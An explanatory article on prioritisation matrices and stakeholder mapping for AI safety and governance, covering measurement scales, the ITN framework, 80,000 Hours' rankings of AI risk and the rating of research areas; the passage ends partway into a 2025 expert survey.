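# Prioritisation matrices for AI safety problems, and stakeholder mapping for AI governance

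## What prioritisation matrices and stakeholder maps are

A prioritisation matrix is a table or grid for scoring options on two or more axes and ranking them by the result. People use one when they have more problems than they have the money or staff to work on. In AI safety, the user could be a foundation with ten million dollars to give away, a research group choosing its next project, or a regulator with thirty inspectors. The problems range from biased hiring software to AI-assisted weapons design and AI systems that escape human control. Users still have to make the choice themselves, but filling in the matrix makes them write down why one problem comes before another, so other people can dispute the reasons.

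A stakeholder map sorts people and organisations instead of problems. A stakeholder is anyone who can influence a decision or is affected by it, and the map places stakeholders by, for example, how much power they have over the decision. A funder that has chosen a problem still needs to know who could act on it, who could block the work and who suffers if nobody acts.

### Three common grids

A funder who wants to know where effort pays will usually set impact against tractability. Impact, which many sources call importance, is how much good solving a problem would do or how much harm it would prevent. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra effort would bring. (The ITN framework adds neglectedness, or how little money and labour already go to the problem.)

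A regulator or safety engineer who wants to know what is most dangerous will more often draw a risk matrix, with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Specialists in systems reliability, information security and natural disasters all grade severity in this way, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which applies the method to the ways that AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) can mislead their users. The assessor usually picks a likelihood level based on the available evidence, expert judgement and professional experience, rather than calculating a probability from data. AI risk researchers now collect such judgements on a large scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, reports how 272 experts judged the severity of 24 kinds of AI risk.

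The power-interest grid is a stakeholder mapping tool for someone who already has a plan and needs to know whom to deal with. It places stakeholders by their power over the plan and their interest in it.

The impact-tractability grid and the risk matrix can rank the same problems differently. The four problems below have scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high), invented only to illustrate the arithmetic.

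| Problem | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Impact | Tractability | Impact × tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that escape human control | 3 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Biased screening of benefit claims | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| AI-assisted design of a pathogen | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Voice-cloning fraud | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Escape from human control ranks first on the risk matrix, and voice-cloning fraud ranks last. On impact and tractability, benefit screening ranks first, fraud second and escape last. The impact scores are in the same order as the risk scores, so the change comes from tractability alone. In this made-up world, nobody knows how to keep the agents under control, but banks could do a lot about cloned voices next month.

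Each order suits a different decision. A regulator deciding which hazard most needs an emergency plan has reason to use the risk matrix, while a funder with one grant to place has reason to use the other grid. It would be a mistake to hand out grants in order of danger, because the most dangerous problem isn't always the one where a grant achieves the most.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

Multiplying the scores in that table assumes that a 4 is twice a 2, and whether it is depends on the kind of scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), defines four kinds, and its terms are the ones usually used. On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts. On an ordinal scale, they give only an order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder stone but the gap between neighbouring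 numbers has no fixed size. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, as with temperature in Celsius, so 20 degrees is not "twice as hot" as 10. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, as with length, money or a count of deaths, and it is the only kind on which "twice as much" is meaningful.

Stevens tied each kind of scale to the statistics that people may use with it. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates his rule: a statistic is acceptable only if it remains valid when someone replaces one legitimate set of numbers with another. For example, someone can convert lengths from inches to centimetres. An ordinal scale allows many more changes, because any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original.

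The ranking in the table changes if the five impact levels stand for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of harm prevented. The levels are still in the same order, and the judges would have ticked the same boxes. But escape from human control now scores 10,000 × 1 = 10,000, benefit screening 3,000, pathogen design 200 and voice-cloning fraud 50. Escape from human control therefore moves from last to first on impact multiplied by tractability.

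*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses a likelihood scale that rises in steps of a factor of ten. Level 8 covers odds between 1 in 10 and certainty, level 7 between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and level 6 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. An event at level 8 is therefore roughly a hundred times as likely as one at level 6, even though the levels are only two apart. The method then uses a lookup table to combine the likelihood level with a severity level into a risk level from 0 to 9.

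Severity can have anchors of this kind too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths, with parallel bands for property damage in dollars. An assessor who uses these bands knows roughly what quantity each level stands for, and can justifiably multiply those quantities.

Many harms from AI aren't measured in deaths or dollars, so *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues for rating severity on an ordinal scale. Its method asks raters only to put harms in order, because they usually have different outlooks and there may be no meaningful number for the distance between a psychological, a financial and a physical harm. That seems right, but someone who has only an order can't justify calling one problem three times as bad as another. They can still report a median, or the share of raters who chose "severe".

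People often use the numbers without settling which kind they have. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Of those, 14 justify their levels in a principled way, using earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. This is indirect evidence about prioritisation matrices, because benchmarks test models and do not rank problems, but their severity levels are the same sort of scale as the 1-to-5 scales in matrices.

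How much this matters is a matter of dispute among statisticians. Stevens himself was fairly relaxed. He wrote that means of ordinal scores go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, and then granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to useful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to the whole scheme as a guide to choosing statistics, and complain that its later users never dealt with the criticisms that it met from the start. Nobody needs to settle that argument to read a ranking sensibly. If two options sit far apart on every axis, almost any numbering will keep them in order. If they sit close together, or one leads on impact and the other on tractability, it is worth relabelling the scale to see whether the order survives. (For risk matrices there are formal proofs that the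 order can come out wrong.)

### Adding, multiplying and screening

Someone who has scored each problem on two axes still has to combine the scores. Adding them lets a high score on one axis make up for a low one on the other at a fixed rate. In the invented table, adding impact and tractability gives 7 each to benefit screening and fraud, 6 to escape from human control and 5 to pathogen design. Multiplying puts pathogen design (6) above escape (5), because a 1 on either axis keeps the product low.

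Multiplying is justified when one quantity scales the other. Expected harm is the probability of an event times the harm it would do, and the good done by a grant is roughly the size of the problem times the share of it that the grant would solve. But the scores may not be proportional to these quantities. If each step up the scale represents a tenfold increase, the scores are logarithms. Since log(*p* × *s*) = log *p* + log *s*, adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the quantities, and multiplying the scores gives a number with no clear meaning.

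*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's safety framework as defining risk as likelihood × severity × observability, on a range from 1 to 64, where hazards that are harder to detect score higher. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, which would fit the top score of 64, a frequent and grave hazard that is easy to spot scores 16 (4 × 4 × 1), and so does a rare and grave hazard that is very hard to spot (1 × 4 × 4). A safety team would presumably want to treat those two very differently. The framework also gives a longer formula, frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability), which combines addition and multiplication. A lasting harm can make up for a slow onset because the two are added, while a low frequency reduces the whole score because it multiplies the rest.

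With a pass-or-fail screen, the user sets a minimum score on one axis and drops every problem below it before ranking the rest, without combining scores across axes. A funder who requires a tractability of at least 2 would drop escape from human control from the table, whatever its impact. A regulator who considers only problems of severity 5 would keep escape and pathogen design and drop the other two. Screens suit ordinal scales because they use only the order of the scores. However, they don't account for how far a problem falls short, so one that is a single level below the minimum is dropped even if it has the top score on every other axis.

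### Who counts as a stakeholder

Stakeholder mapping developed in business management, and writers on the subject have never agreed on whether to include people without power. R. Edward Freeman's 1984 book *Strategic Management* defined a stakeholder broadly, as any person or group who influences whether the organisation reaches its goals or is affected when it does. Bryson (2004), in *Stakeholder Identification and Analysis Techniques*, compares this with several later definitions. The narrowest, from Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann in 1998, covers only people or small groups with the power to respond to an organisation, negotiate with it and change its future. Bryson, who writes for managers of public bodies, advises them to start from a broad definition that includes the "nominally powerless", because the definition affects "who and what counts".

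The practical reason to map stakeholders is that plans fail when planners ignore people who matter to the plan's success. Bryson cites Paul Nutt's analysis of 400 strategic decisions, half of which failed, meaning they were never carried out, were only partly carried out, or produced poor results. Nutt traced this largely to decision makers who neglected the interests and knowledge of key stakeholders. His finding is a good reason to consider people who can make a plan fail, but a much weaker reason to consider people who can't.

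### The power-interest grid and its origin

A. L. Mendelow, whom textbooks and training guides usually credit with the power-interest grid, plotted power against dynamism rather than interest. *Environmental Scanning* (Mendelow, 1981) was meant to help companies decide which outside parties to watch and how closely. An analyst first lists the stakeholders, then rates four sources of each one's power on five-point scales: resources that the company needs, the ability to limit its alternatives, authority and influence. Dynamism is how fast the basis of a stakeholder's power is changing, and is the sum of two more five-point ratings. The analyst then splits the list at the mean on each axis.

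That gives four boxes with four levels of effort. Powerful stakeholders get continuous scanning if their environment is changing, and irregular scanning, prompted by crises, if it is static. Weak stakeholders in a changing environment are checked periodically, because they may gain power later. Weak stakeholders in a static environment are marked "NIL", and Mendelow explains that effort spent on them would tend to be wasted and that the company need not make anyone responsible for them. Because the mean separates high power from low, adding a very powerful ministry to the list raises the threshold and can move a middling trade union from "high power" to "low power", even though the union hasn't changed.

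The version with interest on the second axis goes by "Mendelow 1991". Horton and Pilkington (2014), in *Rolling Back from the Power/Interest Matrix*, cite it at second hand, through Gerry Johnson and Kevan Scholes's textbook *Exploring Corporate Strategy*, and place it in the proceedings of the second International Conference on Information Systems. The 1981 paper appeared in that conference's proceedings, so the later date looks like a slip that successive guides have copied. Whoever drew it first, the power-interest grid is now the standard one. University of Birmingham guidance on managing change gives the usual labels:

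| | Low interest | High interest |
|---|---|---|
| **High power** | Keep satisfied | Engage closely and influence actively |
| **Low power** | Monitor (minimum effort) | Keep informed |

In Eden and Ackermann's terms, stakeholders with both power and interest are "players", those with power alone are "context setters", those with interest alone are "subjects", and the rest are "the crowd". Bryson describes a way to build the grid in which a planning team tapes four flip-chart sheets to a wall, writes each stakeholder's name on a sticky label, and moves the labels until everyone in the team accepts the positions. The finished grid records what the team believes about the stakeholders, who may never see it.

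*Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project*, a draft guide from the AI-auditing non-profit ForHumanity, places an AI project's stakeholders on the grid of power and interest. Senior executives, key investors and regulators go in the "manage closely" box. Directors without direct involvement and government bodies that are not actively regulating have power but little interest. End users, academics and non-governmental organisations have interest but little power. The general public and most of the media go in the "monitor" box.

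### Power, legitimacy and urgency

In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a richer model to explain which stakeholders managers actually attend to. They called the priority that managers give a stakeholder its salience, which depends on power, legitimacy and urgency. A stakeholder has power if it can make the organisation do something it otherwise wouldn't. A claim is legitimate if people generally regard it as proper, and urgent if it can't wait and matters a great deal to whoever makes it. The model was influential, and *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* reviews the literature that grew from it.

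Managers see each attribute as either present or absent, and a stakeholder's salience rises with the number they see as present. This gives seven types of stakeholder with at least one attribute. Managers give immediate attention to a stakeholder with all three. A stakeholder with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power is "dependent" and needs a powerful ally or the managers' goodwill to advance the claim.

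Suppose that, in the benefit-screening problem from the invented table, software wrongly flags a claimant as a fraud and her payments stop. Her claim is legitimate, and it is urgent because her rent is due. The power-interest grid places her with other low-power stakeholders, next to an academic who is curious about the system. The three attributes distinguish her from the academic but don't give her priority. A simple count of attributes puts her level with a pressure group that has power and an urgent demand but no legitimate claim. And because the model describes what managers notice, it doesn't establish that they should notice her.

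### How badly affected people end up in the corner

The main fault of the power-interest grid, as the University of Birmingham guidance acknowledges, is that most of the effort goes to the most powerful stakeholders, so the people most affected by a change may be neglected. This is to be expected, because the grid began as a way for an organisation to manage those who could help or hurt it. People whom the organisation can hurt, but who can't hurt it back, matter little for that purpose.

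The wrongly flagged claimant may not even reach the grid. Mendelow has the analyst list stakeholders by asking who "could influence the ability of the organization to realize its goals", and a single claimant has no such influence. If she does get on the list, she will score low on power. She will also score low on interest as the word is usually defined, despite what is at stake for her. Cleveland State University's *Chapter 5. Stakeholder Management*, a textbook chapter for project managers, defines interest as a stakeholder's level of concern about the project's activities and outcomes, and a person who has never heard of the screening software can't be concerned about it. So she lands in the "minimum effort" corner although she may lose more than anyone else on the map. This will be common with AI systems that make decisions about people who never use them.

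If she finds out and her interest rises, the standard label for her box becomes "keep informed". That is the lowest of the five levels of participation in another of Bryson's tools, below consult, involve, collaborate and empower. ForHumanity acknowledges that traditional processes have often neglected this box and relabels it "actively engage". The new label helps the end users in the box more than it helps people who are affected by a system without using it. ForHumanity's guide includes these "passive recipients" in a separate diagram, but not in its examples for the power-interest grid.

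Some stakeholders can't speak for themselves, so even a well-meaning organisation has to rely on others to speak for them. *All about stakeholders*, an article from the accountancy body ACCA, asks how reliably environmental pressure groups interpret what the natural environment needs, and finds that this doubt makes such claims very hard to build into a decision.

Bryson points out that knowledge from a power-interest grid can also help advance the interests of the relatively powerless, and he treats the choice of key stakeholders as a political one with ethical consequences that no technique removes. An advocate for the claimants could use the same map to find out which minister or auditor to approach. But she would need to have that aim, and know about the claimants, before she used the map. To find them, she would need a score for how much harm each group stands to suffer, which neither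 power nor interest measures.

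## How AI risk was ranked among world problems

People first applied the ITN framework to AI safety when asking a broader question, whether extra money and people should go to AI risk rather than to malaria, nuclear war or factory farming. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, created the framework and used an informal version to choose causes. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, then developed a numerical version with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as it explains in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk first since 2016.

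### The value of an extra dollar

A funder wants to know how much good one more dollar would do. For most large problems nobody can estimate that directly, so 80,000 Hours splits it into three ratios:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar)

"% of problem solved" and "% more resources" each appear once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so they cancel and leave the quantity on the left. The first ratio is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. Neglected problems score well on the third because a dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget than of a large one.

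Let *V* be the value of solving the whole problem, *r* the resources already going to it, and *p*(*r*) the share of the problem that those resources solve. An extra dollar is worth *V* × *p*′(*r*), where *p*′ is the slope of *p*. Multiplying and dividing by *r* gives *V* × [*r* × *p*′(*r*)] × [1/*r*], the product of the same three factors.

Tractability here is measured relative to existing effort. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, from February 2017, reports a switch from a qualitative score to the share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve, and credits work by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Doubling the effort might remove 10% to 100% of the damage from an easy problem, but 1% of the damage from one where progress is slow.

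Two invented problems show how the factors trade off. In both, 1% more resources would solve 0.05% of the problem.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving all of it | 100 units | 10 units |
| Current spending | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Cost of 1% more resources | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Good done by 1% more resources | 0.05 units | 0.005 units |
| Good done per extra $1 million, at that rate | 0.005 units | 0.05 units |

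If problem A is ten times as important as problem B, but adding 1% to A's resources costs a hundred times as much as adding 1% to B's, an extra dollar does ten times as much good on B.

### Diminishing returns and minimum useful scale

The example assumes that 1% more resources solves the same share of each problem, even though one has a hundred times the other's funding. This holds if returns are logarithmic. If *p*(*r*) = *a* × ln *r* + *b*, then *r* × *p*′(*r*) = *a* at every level of spending. Going from $10 million to $20 million solves as much of the problem as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/*r*. Tractability is then a fixed property of the problem, and neglectedness accounts for the whole effect of how much is already spent on it.

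There is a decent argument that returns to research diminish roughly logarithmically, because nobody knows in advance how much work an unsolved question needs. If the answer is as likely to cost between $10 million and $20 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion, each doubling of spending adds the same chance of finding it. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically because people take the best opportunities first.

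But suppose that progress on B requires a secure laboratory costing $50 million a year, and anything less achieves nothing. Then the figure for B at $10 million is zero instead of the 0.05% in the example, and an extra $1 million does no good. A donor with $1 million should give it to A, although B is just as neglected as before.

A donor with $40 million could bring B's funding to the $50 million it needs. If the laboratory would solve 10% of B, the donation would do 1 unit of good, compared with about 0.2 units if spent on A. So the large donor should choose B, even though the small donor should choose A, and a single published ranking can't show both.

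80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at a very small scale, but doubts that this is common for whole problems and expects it more often inside organisations. It adds that early work has a second benefit, because the first people to study a neglected problem may find it easier than expected. This is a fair reply where exploring is cheap, but a weaker one where progress requires expensive equipment, as it often does in AI research.

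Low spending on a problem can also be a sign that it is hard to solve. 80,000 Hours estimates that ageing causes almost two thirds of ill health worldwide, yet few institutes study its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think ageing is very hard to slow down. Neglectedness is a good sign only when other funders have avoided a problem for bad reasons, such as not valuing the people who would benefit. 80,000 Hours thinks this applies to future generations, who can't vote or buy anything.

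*Against neglectedness* goes further and argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. It proposes measuring solvability at the margin, which is the progress that the next unit of effort would bring. In principle this is a better measure, and it makes a separate neglectedness score unnecessary. It is harder to apply, though, because an assessor can look up spending on a problem but usually has to guess how much progress more effort would bring. A 2025 expert survey of 105 technical research areas also leaves neglectedness out of its score.

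### The scores of 2016 to 2019

80,000 Hours first published its framework article, by Robert Wiblin, in April 2016 and last updated it in October 2019. In the updated version every two points on any factor stand for a tenfold difference. Importance runs from 0 to 16, neglectedness from 0 to 12 and tractability from 0 to 8. These are some of the anchors:

| Points | Importance: cut in extinction risk | Importance: healthy years saved each year | Neglectedness: current annual spending | Tractability: share solved by doubling effort |
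|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | $100,000 or less | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | $10 million | 100% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 100 | $100 billion | 0.01% |

Because the points are logarithms, users add them. A problem with 16 for importance, 12 for neglectedness and 0 for tractability gets 28. If one person works on this problem and a second joins, the doubled effort solves 0.01% of it. Solving all of it would cut extinction risk by 10%, so the second person cuts the risk by 0.001%, which matches the figure that 80,000 Hours gives for a total of 28.

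The weak point of this scale is how it equates benefits in different columns. Cutting extinction risk by 0.1% scores 12 points, the same as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year or raising world output by $10 trillion a year. 80,000 Hours calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain and sensitive to moral views, and says it can't fully explain the reasoning behind them. Someone who thinks reducing extinction risk is worth a hundredth of what the table implies would lower the score for AI risk by four points and leave the score for malaria unchanged.

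80,000 Hours was reasonably confident that one problem ranked above another if their scores differed by at least four points. It treated a gap of three or less as a close call.

The gap between the highest- and lowest-rated areas was larger in 2016. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that the scores implied AI risk, the highest-rated area, was over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated. A factor of a thousand is six points on the later rubric. Readers could take a quiz to see how different assumptions changed the results.

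80,000 Hours warned that the scores could suggest 10,000-fold differences between problems, and gave two reasons to believe the real differences are smaller. A very high score may contain an unnoticed mistake, and work on a problem that looks unimportant may turn out to be useful in unforeseen ways. The first reason applies most strongly to the top-ranked problem, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

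### The ranking in 2026

80,000 Hours still publishes a ranking of world problems, but without scores. Its staff dropped the numerical weights because the rough calculations behind them weren't the main basis for their views, and because the numbers looked more precise than they were. They have described surveying colleagues and outside advisers, with one person deciding how to combine the answers.

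In April 2026, 80,000 Hours listed its core problems in this order: loss of control of AI, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. A separate group of "emerging priorities" included the moral status of digital minds, the gradual loss of human influence to AI systems, and catastrophic misuse of AI. Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026), a repost of the list from January, has the same first three problems.

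Much of this dates from a revision in June 2025. Until then, the entry on AI mainly covered systems that might develop goals at odds with human interests. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) announced a new entry near the top on AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of one or more countries. The revision also moved nuclear weapons into the entry on great power conflict. 80,000 Hours removed three "meta" problems, including research into priorities itself, because its staff had never found a good way to rank them against the problems they were supposed to help with.

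The case for putting AI first still uses the framework's terms. *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) bases it on the scale of the challenges and the neglected opportunities to work on them. But much of the ranking depends on values and forecasts that come before any scoring, and 80,000 Hours is unusually open about these. It believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) may arrive soon and transform the world, prioritises existential risks, cares about all future generations, and is willing to back work that may well achieve nothing.

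For a reader who rejects all four, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. If the reader also thinks that animals don't matter morally, global health might come first. A reader who cares only about people alive today, but expects transformative AI by 2030, would plausibly still put AI and biological risks at the top, since both threaten those people. So the ranking depends more on a forecast about technology, and less on longtermism (the view that helping future generations is a key moral priority), than critics might suppose.

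80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that the exact order of its list is wrong somewhere. It stopped investigating problems unrelated to AI after changing its strategy in April 2025, so the positions of global health and factory farming rest mostly on older research. A problem may rank low because it is less pressing or because nobody has reassessed it.

### Twelve research areas rated in 2022

Someone who accepts that AI risk is the top problem still has to choose what to work on. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside applied the three factors to technical research in the fifth post of their series on "pragmatic AI safety". They gave each of 12 areas one to three dots per factor, shown here as numbers.

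| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (AI that avoids gaining more power than it needs) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI (models that output only what they hold to be true) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy research | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause mistakes) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
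| Anomaly detection (flagging unfamiliar hazards) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty (confidence levels that operators can rely on) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Trojan horse models (finding misbehaviour that a secret trigger sets off) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency (understanding how models work inside) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine learning to improve leaders' forecasts and decisions | 2 | 3 | 2 |
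| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Nine of the 12 areas have the top rating for importance and none has the lowest, so the ranking depends mostly on the other two columns. Power-averseness, honest AI, moral decision-making and cyberdefence tie for first place whether the dots are added or multiplied, and transparency comes last or joint last. Transparency has low scores on two factors because the field had a large community and tens of millions of dollars in US defence research money, and because, in Hendrycks and Woodside's view, it had repeatedly missed its own goals.

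Before rating anything, they also left out areas where safety research would be hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable in general. A funder who isn't worried about that overlap would start from a longer list.

The neglectedness scores are based on different kinds of evidence. For power-averseness and moral decision-making, the evidence is a rough headcount ("a handful"). For anomaly detection, it is citations. The most cited paper had a little over 1,000, compared with more than 10,000 for one on adversarial robustness. For cyberdefence, the stated reason is that security researchers lack computing power, which doesn't indicate how many of them there are. Two problems with three dots each may therefore have quite different amounts of existing work.

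Minimum scale also matters in adversarial robustness. The area was crowded overall, but Hendrycks and Woodside observed that few people studied it in larger systems because academics couldn't get the computing power. That work was expensive, so a small grant would have changed little.

Neglectedness ratings go out of date faster than the others. Hendrycks and Woodside predicted that honest AI would soon be less neglected because it was easy to interest other machine-learning researchers in the idea. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, about 1,000 people worldwide were working on AI alignment and control (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and keeping them in check if they don't) by mid-2026, and the number working on many other AI risks was in the tens. Neither figure is broken down into the 12 areas, so a funder can't use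 them to update the old three-dot ratings and would need a new count for each area.

Even for AI risk as a whole, the number of people working to reduce the risks depends on who is counted. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours put it at "less than 10,000". On the 2019 rubric, a problem with 10,000 full-time staff scores 4 points for neglectedness, one with 1,000 scores 6, and one with 10 scores 10. Funding comparisons also vary. The March list puts funding for preventing engineered pandemics at a five-hundredth of climate funding, while 80,000 Hours' later guide says only that climate change receives over 10 times more. Both can be true, but a 500-fold difference in funding changes the score by more than five points, while a 10-fold difference changes it by two.

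### Blurred factors and broad bundles

Importance, tractability and neglectedness aren't independent, as critics often object. Multiplying the three ratios in the formula still gives the right answer, even if tractability changes with every dollar, provided the assessor measures all of them at the same level of spending. But people who rate the factors in words risk counting one fact several times, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges of the informal version. For example, a neglected problem looks important because nobody has reduced it yet, and tractable because nobody has tried the easy ideas.

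In the 2022 ratings, for example, the shortage of researchers counted twice in favour of power-averseness. Hendrycks and Woodside gave the area three dots for neglectedness because only a handful of people worked on it. Under tractability, they cited an abundance of easy research opportunities "since almost no work has been performed in this area". They gave it two dots for tractability, so the effect may have been small.

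Results also depend on how an assessor defines a problem. "Combating malaria" will look better than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. 80,000 Hours concedes that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. At the extreme, one poor person who receives no aid could count as a separate and wholly neglected problem, although helping that person does no more good than helping the next. The formula can't score such a problem, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

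A broad entry in a matrix, such as a single row for "AI safety", can hide large differences between the areas it covers. In a hypothetical AI safety portfolio of $100 million, $90 million goes to a crowded area and $10 million to a small one. Solving either would do 50 units of good. Adding 1% to the crowded area's budget would solve 0.01% of its problem, while adding 1% to the small area's budget would solve 0.05%. An extra $1 million divided according to the existing split would do 0.03 units of good. Spent entirely on the small area, it would do about 0.25 units, or eight times as much.

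That is a good reason for 80,000 Hours to have split its AI entry in 2025. The drawback is that each new entry is more neglected than the old one simply because it is smaller. 80,000 Hours thinks power grabs may deserve extra people even more than AI takeover does, partly because so few people work on them. It adds that power grabs may not be a large extra problem if work on its other priorities succeeds. An importance score for power grabs should therefore cover only the harm that would remain after that other work.

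A reader of an earlier version of the list ran into a different difficulty. *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k priorities list*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares three of the published summaries:

| Problem | Place on the list | Impact | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Top | Very large | Somewhat neglected | Moderate |
| Nuclear security | Second | Large | Not very neglected | Somewhat to moderate |
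| Factory farming | Lower | Large | Moderately neglected | Moderate |

Factory farming is rated at least as high as nuclear security on every factor, and higher on neglectedness. If the verbal ratings are levels on a scale, no weighting of the factors can put nuclear security ahead. The reader guessed that an unstated judgement about long-term value had influenced the ranking.

That guess fits the framework article, in which 80,000 Hours says that in practice it judges scale by the significance for future generations. Two problems can both be called "large" and still differ in scale by a factor of a hundred once a small chance of ending civilisation is counted. The label then leaves out the difference that decides the ranking. Dropping numerical scores avoids false precision but gives readers less to check. In the 2026 list, great power conflict, which now includes nuclear weapons, still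 ranks above factory farming.

### Estimating cost-effectiveness directly

If multiplying the three factors gives the good done per dollar, there is little point in using them when a direct estimate is available, as it often is in health. According to 80,000 Hours, British and US government bodies will pay over $1 million to save a life, while GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has found some that can save a child's life for $3,000. A donor can compare the two without knowing the total size of either health problem or how much other people spend on it.

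Direct estimates also avoid the assumption of diminishing returns, and they apply to specific things that people pay for, such as a laboratory, a researcher's salary or a lobbying campaign, rather than to "AI risk" as a whole. An area that scores badly overall may still contain a promising project.

One reason to keep the factors is that some quantities are easier to judge in parts. Few people could say how much good another $1,000 would do in technical AI safety, or notice if someone else's answer were wildly wrong. They may do better with separate questions about the value of solving the problem, the progress that doubling the field would bring, and the field's present size. 80,000 Hours recommends its framework mainly for political advocacy, original research and areas without well-studied projects, all of which are common in AI safety. Tractability still has to be guessed, but other people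 can see where that guess enters the estimate.

Cotton-Barratt's colleague Max Dalton took a more direct approach and built a mathematical model of how extra money and people advance AI safety. He meant it to compare technical research with strategic work, such as studying the politics of AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Cotton-Barratt, reports that technical projects suited the model better because their results are easier to track. Which work to prioritise also depended on when AGI would arrive. If it were five years away, researchers should perhaps do only the most essential work, while thirty years would leave time for theory.

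A sensible compromise is to use the three factors to shortlist problems, and then to estimate what particular projects would achieve. Even then, the right measure of importance depends on the project. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* uses the example of cash transfers to poor households. Someone inventing a new form of help needs to consider the total size of the problem it could help solve, while someone expanding an existing programme needs to consider how badly off each recipient is. Similarly, a researcher inventing a lie detector needs to know how many AI systems might deceive their users, but a funder paying for ten more audits needs to know how dangerous those ten systems are.

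### Significance, persistence and contingency

The philosophers William MacAskill (a co-founder of 80,000 Hours), Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder developed a three-factor framework for valuing an event by its long-run effects. Significance is how good or bad the resulting state of affairs is while it lasts, persistence is how long that state lasts, and contingency is how far it depends on the event rather than coming about anyway.

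Suppose one AI policy would prevent a harm of 10 units a year for 20 years, but there's a 90% chance someone else would prevent it anyway. Its value is 10 × 20 × 0.1 = 20 units. A second policy would stop a regime from using AI to stay in power for 500 years and do 2 units of harm a year, and there's a 50% chance someone else would stop it anyway. Its value is 2 × 500 × 0.5 = 500 units. An assessor who compared only the annual harm would choose the first policy.

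The framework replaces importance with something more detailed, but a funder still needs to know what extra work would achieve. According to Pablo's (2022) summary in an edit to the Effective Altruism Forum's article on the ITN framework, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder hold that separate factors for tractability and neglectedness suit diminishing returns, especially logarithmic ones. Where returns are linear, so that the hundredth grant achieves as much as the first, it may be more natural to use importance and a single second factor. Their version includes "leverage", the ratio of what the next unit of work achieves to the average so far. Leverage is below one when returns diminish and above one when they increase, so a field about to reach its minimum useful scale can score well without a separate judgement that it is neglected.

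## The 2025 expert survey of 105 technical research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) gathered ratings of 105 technical research areas from 53 experts, whereas Hendrycks and Woodside had rated 12 areas themselves in 2022. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the results in May 2025 to help funders and policymakers decide which research to support. The results include each area's average scores and number of raters, so readers can check how much its rank depends on one or two answers.

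### Who rated what

O'Brien and colleagues took most of their list from recent reviews of the field and revised it after consulting about 15 experts. The list has 20 categories, such as interpretability, cybersecurity and multi-agent interactions, each with several areas. It covers technical work on AI models and their immediate surroundings, such as the hardware they run on, but not governance or policy research.

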